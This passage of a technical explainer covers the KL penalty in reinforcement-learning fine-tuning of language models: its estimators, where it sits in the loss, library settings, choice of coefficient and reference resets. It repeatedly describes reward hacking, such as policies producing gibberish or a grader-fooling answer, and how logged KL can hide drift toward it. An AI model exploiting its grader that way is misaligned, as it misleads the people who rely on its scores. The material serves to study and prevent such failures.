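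The KL penalty still did not prevent reward hacking. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues tuned a network that writes molecules as strings of letters. They noticed that it could exploit the reward by producing the one-letter molecule "N" again and again, or long chains of carbon, so they added special penalties for both.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) then applied the penalty to conversation. Chatbots trained with it became more polite and cheerful, which people responded to well, and their language stayed plausible.

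Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied the penalty to the pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices. They used it to encourage varied output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty was also part of the task, because annotators judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and happy, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. For continuations of 24 tokens, they adjusted β during training to reach a KL of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for vivid description.

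The paper also reports an experiment without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the grader. The classifier rated the results as 99.97% likely to be positive, but the text was gibberish, and the paper's samples for three different prompts were the same string of words. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish.

A short identity explains why the entropy bonus was not enough:

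−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y)

An entropy bonus supplies only the first term, which rewards variety whether or not the text is plausible. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that a policy can also raise its entropy by writing longer answers. The second term rewards text that the reference finds likely. Used alone, it removes variety, because the best policy always writes the single most likely answer, and short answers tend to be more likely. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the log-probability under its own starting version as the only reward. The model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 63.5% at the best checkpoint to 19.6% at the end of training.

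In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the KL penalty from a model that had already been through SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They subtracted the penalty at every token, with β = 0.02, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. They also wanted to stop the model from getting worse at reading-comprehension benchmarks, but the penalty did not prevent this. In a test on their smallest model, even a coefficient 100 times larger did not restore the scores, and it reduced the reward sharply. Mixing pre-training text into the updates worked better. A likely reason is that the penalty averages KL only over the prompts used in RL, so it constrains behaviour on other text only indirectly. According to Lambert, the KL penalty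 to a reference model was still the most common form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior* distribution, multiplies each possibility's probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence (its *likelihood*), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes π* the updated distribution, or *posterior*. A larger β weakens the evidence, so a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains in plain language.

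A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so we first subtract the highest reward from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. At β = 1 the likelihoods are then 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. If we draw answers from the reference and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, the kept answers follow π* exactly, without any training. This method rejects 76% of the draws at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.5.

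RL fine-tuning instead adjusts the network's weights to bring its distribution as close as possible to π*, which statisticians call *variational inference*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that act over many steps. In practice, the match may be poor. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training episodes, their policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

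Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that plain reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over several if they tie. Better exploration or a better grader would not prevent this, because even with a perfect reward, any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the expected reward. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Even for a task with one best output, they say, a full distribution is useful because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and take a majority vote over several samples.

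More recent evidence on collapse is mixed. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a small Gemma model learned to write database queries without a penalty. Its entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy then levelled off. With a small penalty early in training, accuracy kept improving for longer. But Mittal and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with no penalty, for 500 to 1,000 steps, and found training stable and accuracy better. The two results are compatible because the collapse argument is about where optimisation ends, and a finite run may stop long before that.

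When a checker gives 1 to every correct solution, a model can maximise the unpenalised objective by always writing the same correct solution or by writing thousands of different ones. Unpenalised training still tends to narrow the range of solutions, because the more probable of two correct solutions gets the larger expected update. The penalised optimum π*, by contrast, keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as in the reference model.

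The Bayesian reading also separates two ways a run can go wrong, choosing a bad target and failing to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is not a good framework for fine-tuning language models, because methods that approach a target distribution without RL give comparable results. The dispute is more about description than training, since both readings have the same objective and optimum. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

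### Clipping and small learning rates are different brakes

PPO's clipping and a small learning rate also slow changes to the policy, and are easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. Clipping discourages it from moving far from the policy that generated the current batch, and a small learning rate shrinks each step from the current weights.

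| Brake | Distance measured from | Does it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference that usually stays fixed | Yes |
| Clipping | The policy that wrote the current batch | No |
| Small learning rate | Nothing; it shortens each step | No |

Clipping's limit resets with every batch. If each batch raised C's probability by 20%, which is within the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, that probability would go from 0.05 to 0.92 in 16 batches. A small learning rate only makes the same change take more steps. Neither method pulls the policy back once it has moved too far.

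Jaques and colleagues made a similar distinction between their fixed reference and an earlier algorithm that penalised distance from the previous iteration's policy. The two kinds of constraint can also be used together. Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty with β = 0.02 and clipping with ε = 0.2 in the same runs.

In practice, limits that look weaker than the KL penalty, such as the number of training steps, may decide where the policy ends up. With β = 0.02, a reward gap of one point multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better answer by e⁵⁰ under the optimal policy π*. Over 500 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.1 per token, but the total is enough to make a very rare answer dominant. A run with such a small β may use up its training steps while the policy is still far from π*.

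### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL from the initial policy. The score rose roughly linearly, with similar slopes across sizes when all the models had the same reward model. The KL penalty is very unlikely to have caused this pattern, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

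They explained the pattern with a series expansion. The KL is at its minimum at the starting policy, so a small change of size δ raises it in proportion to δ², while the average reward changes in proportion to δ itself. The reward gain is therefore proportional to √KL. For π* with a large β, the constant follows from the closed form:

gain ≈ σ²/β and KL ≈ σ²/(2β²), and therefore gain ≈ σ √(2 KL)

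where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes. The three-answer example is a reason for caution about that inference. In that example, the predicted slope for small changes is 0.81, and the actual ratio of gain to √KL is 0.87 at β = 2, 0.92 at β = 1, 0.98 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 for a policy that always writes C. On a noisy plot these points would look like a straight line, even though the last policy never writes the answers that make up 95% of the reference's output.

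They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form for cases where extreme rewards are at least about as rare under the reference as in a bell curve. For rewards between 0 and 2, the gain cannot exceed √(2 KL). At a KL of 1.11 nats, this limit is 1.49, and the best policy in the example gains 1.03.

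*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the limit with an equation. Averaging ln(π*/π_ref) = r/β − ln Z first over π* and then over π_ref, and subtracting, gives

gain = β × ( KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) )

At β = 1 in the example, the two divergences are 0.25 and 0.21, and they add up to the gain of 0.46. The exact gain depends on both directions of KL. The square root approximates it close to the reference model and is an upper bound further away. Korbak and colleagues listed the square-root pattern as something their Bayesian view did not yet explain. The closed form explains it for optimal policies, but not for the policies a run passes through before it converges.

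Few experiments have tested the square-root relationship since then. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work from 2022 that found the same scaling when the grader was accurate, both for RL and for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient on summarisation and dialogue tasks and plotted the final reward against the final KL. The points were so noisy that the reward did not rise steadily with KL, so they neither confirm nor rule out a square root.

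## Estimating the penalty from samples and placing it in the loss

Training reaches π* only if its steps follow the true gradient of the penalised objective. The expected reward and the KL are both sums over every possible completion, which the code cannot compute, so it estimates the penalty and its gradient from the completions in the batch. Some ways of doing this impose a different penalty from the intended one, or none at all, even though the methods look interchangeable.

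### Three estimators

For a text y drawn from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). The letter r is here a ratio of probabilities, not a reward. A blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, is the usual source for three estimates of the KL from such samples:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average over the policy's own text is exactly the KL. Single values can be negative, and according to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, the sample average is very noisy and can also be negative, even though the KL never is. k2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but its average differs slightly from the KL. k3 is k1 plus r − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's text because Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1. Adding it leaves the average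 unchanged and cancels most of the noise when the two models are close, since log r is then nearly equal to r − 1.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, the KL is 0.005. The standard deviation of a single k1 value is 20 times the KL, while that of a single k3 value is only 1.4 times. With the means 1 apart, the KL is 0.5 and the ratios are 2 and 1.7, so k3's advantage is almost gone. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that k3 can even have infinite variance when the distributions differ greatly in their tails.

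Training code normally computes these quantities for each token, given the text before it, and adds them up. This matters for k3 because the ratio r for a whole completion can be very large. If a completion is 30 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, r is e³⁰, or about 10¹³. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) encountered this problem with diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right and so have no simple token-by-token probabilities. It used k2 instead, which was also the most robust of the three in a test on Sudoku puzzles.

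### Two placements

One option is to put the penalty *in the reward*. The code computes the estimate, treats it as a constant when taking gradients, and subtracts β times the estimate from the reward. InstructGPT did this with k1. The other option is to put the penalty *in the loss*. The code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates through it. GRPO made this popular, using k3.

The two placements give different gradients because the weights affect the average of k in two ways. They change the value of k for a given text, and they change how often the policy writes that text. The product rule gives one term for each:

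∇E_{y∼π}[ k ] = E_{y∼π}[ ∇k ] + E_{y∼π}[ k ∇log π(y) ]

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed, so putting the penalty in the loss produces only the first term of the gradient, while putting it in the reward produces only the second. An estimator of the penalty can therefore be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient.

A case with two tokens is small enough to check by hand.

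| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average over π |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| π_ref | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| r | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The true KL is 0.144. Raising the first token's logit, with the second held fixed, changes log π at a rate of +0.5 for token 1 and −0.5 for token 2. The true gradient of the KL on that logit is therefore 0.5 × 0.693 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.405) × (−0.5) = 0.275. It is positive, so descending it lowers the probability of token 1, back towards the reference's 0.25. The estimators give these gradients:

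| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 | 0.314 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.275 |

When k1 is in the loss, the reference model does not affect its gradient, because the reference model's log-probability does not depend on the weights being trained. The gradient of k1 is just ∇log π, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, so the penalty only adds noise.

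The derivative of k2 is log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, the same term that k1 contributes to the gradient when it is placed in the reward. So k2 is the only estimator that gives the right gradient when placed in the loss by itself, even though it is the only one whose average is biased. Liu and colleagues proved this equivalence, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the same gradient.

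The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) ∇log π, and its average is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos, who use "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, regard any resulting penalty as an accident. Multiplying the added term r − 1 by any constant λ leaves the average of k3 correct but multiplies the average gradient by λ. Two programs could log the same KL on average while one penalises the policy twice as hard as the other.

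With k3 in the reward, the gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, 0.275 − 0.250 = 0.025. A larger mismatch between the policy and the reference can make the penalty push in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference but has fallen to 0.01 under the policy, so r = 50. When the policy samples the token, the correct penalty acts as a bonus of 3.9β, which helps raise the token's probability. k3 in the reward instead deducts 45β and makes the token rarer. k3 in the loss pushes in the right direction but with a weight of 49β, so one rare token can dominate the update.

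If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the policy writes the token fifty times as often as the reference does, the penalty from k3 in the loss is too small instead. The correct deduction is 3.9β, but k3 in the loss applies only 0.98β, and it can never apply more than β, however much more often the policy writes the token. Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty, accurate only near r = 1.

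### What k3 in the loss aims at

Because its gradient belongs to the forward KL, k3 in the loss leads to a different best policy. Tang and Munos give the formula for a choice between single actions:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − reward of y)

where λ is now the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β = 1, λ is 2.11.

| Penalty, β = 1 | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
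|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (π*) | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Forward KL | 0.331 | 0.225 | 0.444 | 1.11 | −0.22 |

At the same β, C, the answer that exploits the grader, is more than twice as likely. The forward KL mainly penalizes the policy for dropping answers that the reference often gives, and the reference rarely gives C. A developer who chose β expecting π* would get considerably weaker protection against reward hacking.

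The gap shrinks when the policy stays closer to the reference, because the two directions of KL agree for small changes. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and plotted training reward against KL. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one that started far from it, with the KL between them as the only objective. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

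### Training runs with each combination

The broadest test comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with fresh on-policy samples for every update. They sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens per problem and used a leave-one-out baseline. They tested k1 and k3, but not k2, in each position, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

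| Estimator and position | On-policy result on MATH |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable for Qwen at β = 1 and for Llama at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse for both models at every β |

The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether Qwen was also unstable with k1 in the loss at β = 0.1. Where those runs stayed stable, they performed much like runs without a penalty, as the zero gradient implies. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, Liu and colleagues also found almost indistinguishable curves for k1 in the loss and for no penalty, which suggests that the added noise is not always harmful.

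Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable combinations on new questions. Two test sets were mathematics, and three were college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the models had not trained on. k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss on all of them. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
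| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The direction is the same for both models, but the gain is largest in different places, so the 19% figure is poor evidence that a correct gradient especially helps with unfamiliar subjects. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy during training, and neither explained the gap in accuracy. They also compared the two combinations at equal β, where the two apply different amounts of pressure. A comparison at equal KL, like the one Tang and Munos made, would separate the effect of a better gradient from that of a better-tuned penalty.

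A further experiment does support the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the product rule. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Although k3 had caused collapse when used only in the reward, the model trained with k3 in both places beat the one with k3 only in the loss on every evaluation, and it did best of all on the science questions.

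A penalty doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Both stable combinations did better on MATH as β fell. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did better than the runs with β = 0.1.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the model keeps generating text while the trainer updates the weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Higher levels allow text from older copies. With β = 0.005, training stayed stable for up to 350 steps with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH showed the same pattern at level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher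 than k3 in the loss.

A likely reason k1 in the loss gets worse with older text is that its gradient, ∇log π, no longer averages to zero when the text comes from the sampler rather than the current policy. Gradient descent on this term then lowers the probability of whatever the sampler wrote, good or bad, which drives the policy away from the sampler.

### Whether a token should pay for what follows it

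The two placements also differ in whether they count later divergence against an earlier token. In the example where B and C begin with "Yes", the best policy at β = 1 gives that token twice its reference probability, a log-ratio of 0.69. The text after "Yes" adds another 0.10 nats on average. The full gradient of the KL counts both amounts against "Yes", 0.79 in total, because writing "Yes" leads to the later divergence. A penalty in the loss usually counts only the 0.69. A deduction from the reward also counts the 0.10 if the code passes later deductions back to earlier tokens.

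Tang and Munos treat the token-level version as an error because it leaves out part of the gradient. In their distillation runs, the full version reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version. It was faster still when they added a leave-one-out baseline or removed the terms for earlier tokens.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the opposite for reasoning and for agents. They argue that the answers are long and the rewards reliable, so penalizing each token for the KL of thousands of later ones does not help. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method that deducts the KL of the whole completion from the reward, averaged 10.6% over seven question sets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with k3 in the loss. Replacing GRPO's fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights, which WARP also uses, raised GRPO's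 average to 34.8%.

WARP is a complete method, so this does not isolate the effect of one setting. The results can also all be true. In distillation the KL is the whole objective, so an incomplete gradient directly reduces progress, whereas in RL the KL only restrains the policy, and a noisier version of it can overwhelm the reward. Shah and colleagues, who favour the full penalty, limited answers to 1,024 tokens in most of their on-policy runs.

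### The missing importance weight

GRPO's penalty has another fault when several updates use the same batch. The importance ratio ρ = π/μ corrects the reward part of the loss for text sampled from the older policy, but the original formula doesn't apply this ratio to the penalty. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) still omitted it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission and proposed multiplying k3 by ρ. Liu and colleagues likewise call for correcting any penalty in the loss. In PPO, a penalty in the reward needs no separate correction because the ratio already multiplies the whole advantage.

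The weight does more than adjust for older text. If gradients flow through ρ as well as through k3, the product rule gives

∇(ρ k3) = ρ k3 ∇log π + ρ (1 − r) ∇log π = ρ k1 ∇log π

The terms in r cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient. This happens even when the policy and the sampler are identical and ρ equals 1, because ρ still has a gradient. In the two-token case, the corrected loss gives 0.275, compared with 0.250 for plain k3.

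*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopted this correction. It explains that plain k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noisy updates accumulate and degrade later samples. The correction was one of several changes DeepSeek made to stabilise training, so its contribution is hard to isolate. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty or none could work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

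The correction partly resolves a disagreement about k3. The researchers all agree that differentiating plain k3 on on-policy text gives a token-level forward-KL gradient. Tang and Munos call this a bug. Zhang and colleagues consider k3 legitimate because it equals a form of KL defined for distributions that need not sum to 1, and they attribute the error to the missing weight. Liu and colleagues prefer k2 in the loss, which kept their model closer to the reference with less variation in reward and length, but they say k3's weaker constraint late in training may sometimes be useful. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 6 points over *DAPO* on competition mathematics, but their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model, so the gains do not isolate the weight's effect.

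### Using the whole vocabulary

All three estimators use only the sampled token, although both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The code can therefore calculate the KL at any one position exactly, as a sum over perhaps 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. This removes the noise from sampling that token, but not the noise from sampling the earlier text. It also removes the placement problem at that position, because the sum contains π explicitly and automatic differentiation accounts for both ways the weights affect the KL. The exact sum takes more memory, since the code has to keep the full set of scores from both models for every position.

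Zhang and Ba's *top-k* estimator keeps most of the benefit with a fraction of the resources. It calculates the KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest. Suppose the policy gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, and the reference gives them 0.80 and 0.15. With k = 2, the exact part is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.15) = 0.056. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.02, so an extra token with a log-ratio of −0.92 contributes 0.02 × (−0.92) = −0.018. The estimate is 0.037 nats. Plain k1 would give 0.12 if the first token were sampled and −0.63 if the second were.

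Adding the two parts gives the right value but a slightly wrong gradient, which pushes probability out of the top k. Zhang and Ba cancel this with a term that is always zero in value but has a gradient of its own. In their search experiments they set k to 32 and used the moving-average reference throughout:

| Penalty | Average accuracy over seven question sets |
|---|---|
| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
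| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with an added push towards rarer tokens | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

For this task, noise and loss of variety seem to have mattered more than the direction of the penalty, which does not fit the simple view that the reverse-KL gradient is best. Plain k3 in the loss already follows the forward KL, and a less noisy version of it gained 7.5 points. Correcting the direction as well gained only 1.6 points, unless something else kept the policy's choices varied. The forward KL held entropy higher for most of training, which is a plausible reason for its success. The extra sampled token hardly mattered at k = 32, where dropping it from the forward version left accuracy at 42.2%.

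### Checking a training library

A formula in a paper or a configuration file does not prove that a penalty is active. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to reason with tools, prints k3 in its objective, but its list of settings gives β as 0.0. The first thing to look up is therefore the coefficient, and then the estimator and its position. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three common libraries:

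| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

Option names and defaults change between versions, so it's better to check the installed code. If the penalty is in the loss and the library makes several updates per batch, the code should multiply the penalty by the importance ratio. Gradients must flow through that ratio with k3 but must be blocked there with k2, because k2 already has the correct derivative.

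A penalty in the reward can go wrong when the library also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose four answers are all correct and their k1 values are 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalised rewards differ by at most 0.006. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as with β = 1. On such prompts β has no effect, and even tiny differences in KL produce full-sized advantages. Leave-one-out advantages without the division avoid this problem.

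The logged KL needs checking separately. The documentation of PyTorch's RL library, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities are passed in as the sampling distribution's. On any other text, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. Even an accurate logged KL is little evidence that the gradient is correct, since k1 in the loss can give an accurate KL value while imposing no penalty.

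A quick test is to check the penalty's gradient at the first update. The policy and the reference are identical then, so the gradient should be zero. If it isn't, the likely cause is k1 in the loss. For a fuller test, a developer can pass the two-token case through the library's own loss function, using one sample of each token, zero reward, β = 1 and no division by the standard deviation. The gradient on the first logit should be 0.275. A value of 0.250 suggests uncorrected k3 in the loss, 0.025 suggests k3 in the reward, and zero suggests that the penalty has no effect.

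## Choosing the penalty's strength and the reference model, or leaving the penalty out

Even a correctly computed penalty can be too weak, too strong or measured from the wrong reference model. The right coefficient β depends on the reference, because updating the reference during training loosens the penalty much as lowering β does. Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, so they need neither a coefficient nor a reference model for it.

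### Fixed values of β

Published values of β span four orders of magnitude. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) started at 1 when training a model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model scoring the summaries. InstructGPT used 0.02 and Anthropic's 2022 assistant used 0.001, also with reward models. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used 0.0001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions and puzzles, with automatic checkers grading the answers.

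These numbers are not directly comparable because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. When GRPO includes the penalty in the loss, dividing by the group's standard deviation σ rescales the rewards but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient, in reward per nat, is βσ. This is 0.5β when 8 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct and 0.24β when only one is. The same β therefore restrains the policy less on prompts where nearly all attempts get the same result.

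The reciprocal, 1/β, is more intuitive because it is the divergence in nats that one point of reward can offset. It is 50 nats for β = 0.02 and 10,000 nats for β = 0.0001. The latter is more than one nat for every token of an 8,000-token answer, so the best policy under the penalty is practically the same as with no penalty. A coefficient that small can matter only by changing the path of training.

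The right β depends on the grader's mistakes. In the three-answer example, the true quality of the best policy peaks at 0.22 when β is about 2.1 and falls when β is lower. If the grader gave the misleading answer C a reward of 0 instead of 2, the best policy with no penalty would always write the correct answer B, for a true quality of 1. With β = 1, the true quality would be only 0.44. Developers don't know the grader's errors in advance, so they try several values of β and compare the results using a score that the policy was not trained on.

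| Signal | β too high | β too low |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | Levels off early | Keeps rising |
| Independent score | Levels off too | Stalls or falls while the measured reward rises |
| KL from the starting model | Stays near zero | Keeps climbing or jumps |
| Sample text | Hard to tell from the reference model's | Repetition, odd symbols, loss of sense |

Lambert's examples of text from over-optimised models include repeated passages, switches between languages, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a very wrong answer. The last is the hardest to notice because the text still looks normal.

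### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues, in their 2019 experiments with GPT-2, chose a target KL and let a feedback rule find β. The rule computes the relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and changes β in proportion:

e = clip( (measured KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. With a measured KL of 6, e is clipped from −0.4 to −0.2 and β falls by 2%. That is the largest change the rule allows in one update, so halving β takes at least 35 updates. These small steps prevent one noisy KL estimate from changing the penalty much, but they also make β slow to rise if the policy suddenly starts to drift.

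The target does not depend on the scale of the rewards. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.5 nats leads to β = 0.74. If every reward doubled, β would settle at 1.48 and the policy would be the same. But someone still has to choose the target, and a fixed target becomes stricter per token as answers grow. A target of 10 nats allows 0.02 nats per token for 500-token answers, but only 0.002 if the answers grow to 5,000 tokens, as they may when a model learns to reason at length. Divergence due to reward hacking also counts towards the target exactly as useful divergence does.

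A fixed schedule is simpler. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and lowered β steadily from 0.012 to 0.004 over the first 500 of 1,000 steps. Lower final values tended to give higher accuracy until about 0.003, where training became unstable. The lowest stable value depended on how old the training text was. Training became unstable at 0.004 when the trainer and the samplers exchanged weights and text every four steps instead of every two.

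Lowering β also makes the gradients larger, which may have contributed to that instability along with the weaker penalty. The training loss is the squared difference between an answer's log-probability under the policy and its log-probability under the optimal policy π*, which includes the reward divided by β. At β = 0.004, one point of reward therefore shifts the target by 250 nats.

### Resetting the reference

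The further a policy must move from its start to be useful, the more a frozen reference restricts it. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss late in training, so the policy's updates shrank. Although β was only 0.0001, the team put the k3 estimator in the loss, where one rare token can dominate. If the policy samples a token that is a million times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the penalty on that token is about 100 even at this β.

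As a remedy, the NVIDIA team periodically copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. The resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data or more samples per prompt, so the published results don't show how much the new reference contributed.

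Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what resets do to the objective. The best policy for the first stage is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy for the second stage is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β) × e^(r/β) = π_ref e^(2r/β). After i stages, the result is the same as for a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i, provided each stage reaches its optimum. Here is the three-answer example with β = 2 and a reset after every stage:

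| Stages completed | Probability of C | KL from latest reference | KL from starting model | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.11 | −0.17 |

Training code normally logs the KL from the latest reference, which hardly changes even as the policy moves steadily towards the answer that fools the grader. Resets limit how far the policy can move in each stage, but not in total. A run with resets should therefore also log the KL from the original model.

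If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller β from the start would do as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation task. They treated a strong reward model as the source of true quality, trained a weaker reward model on its preferences, and used the weaker one as the grader. The table gives the share of summaries that the strong model preferred to the reference summaries, with β tuned for both methods:

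| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

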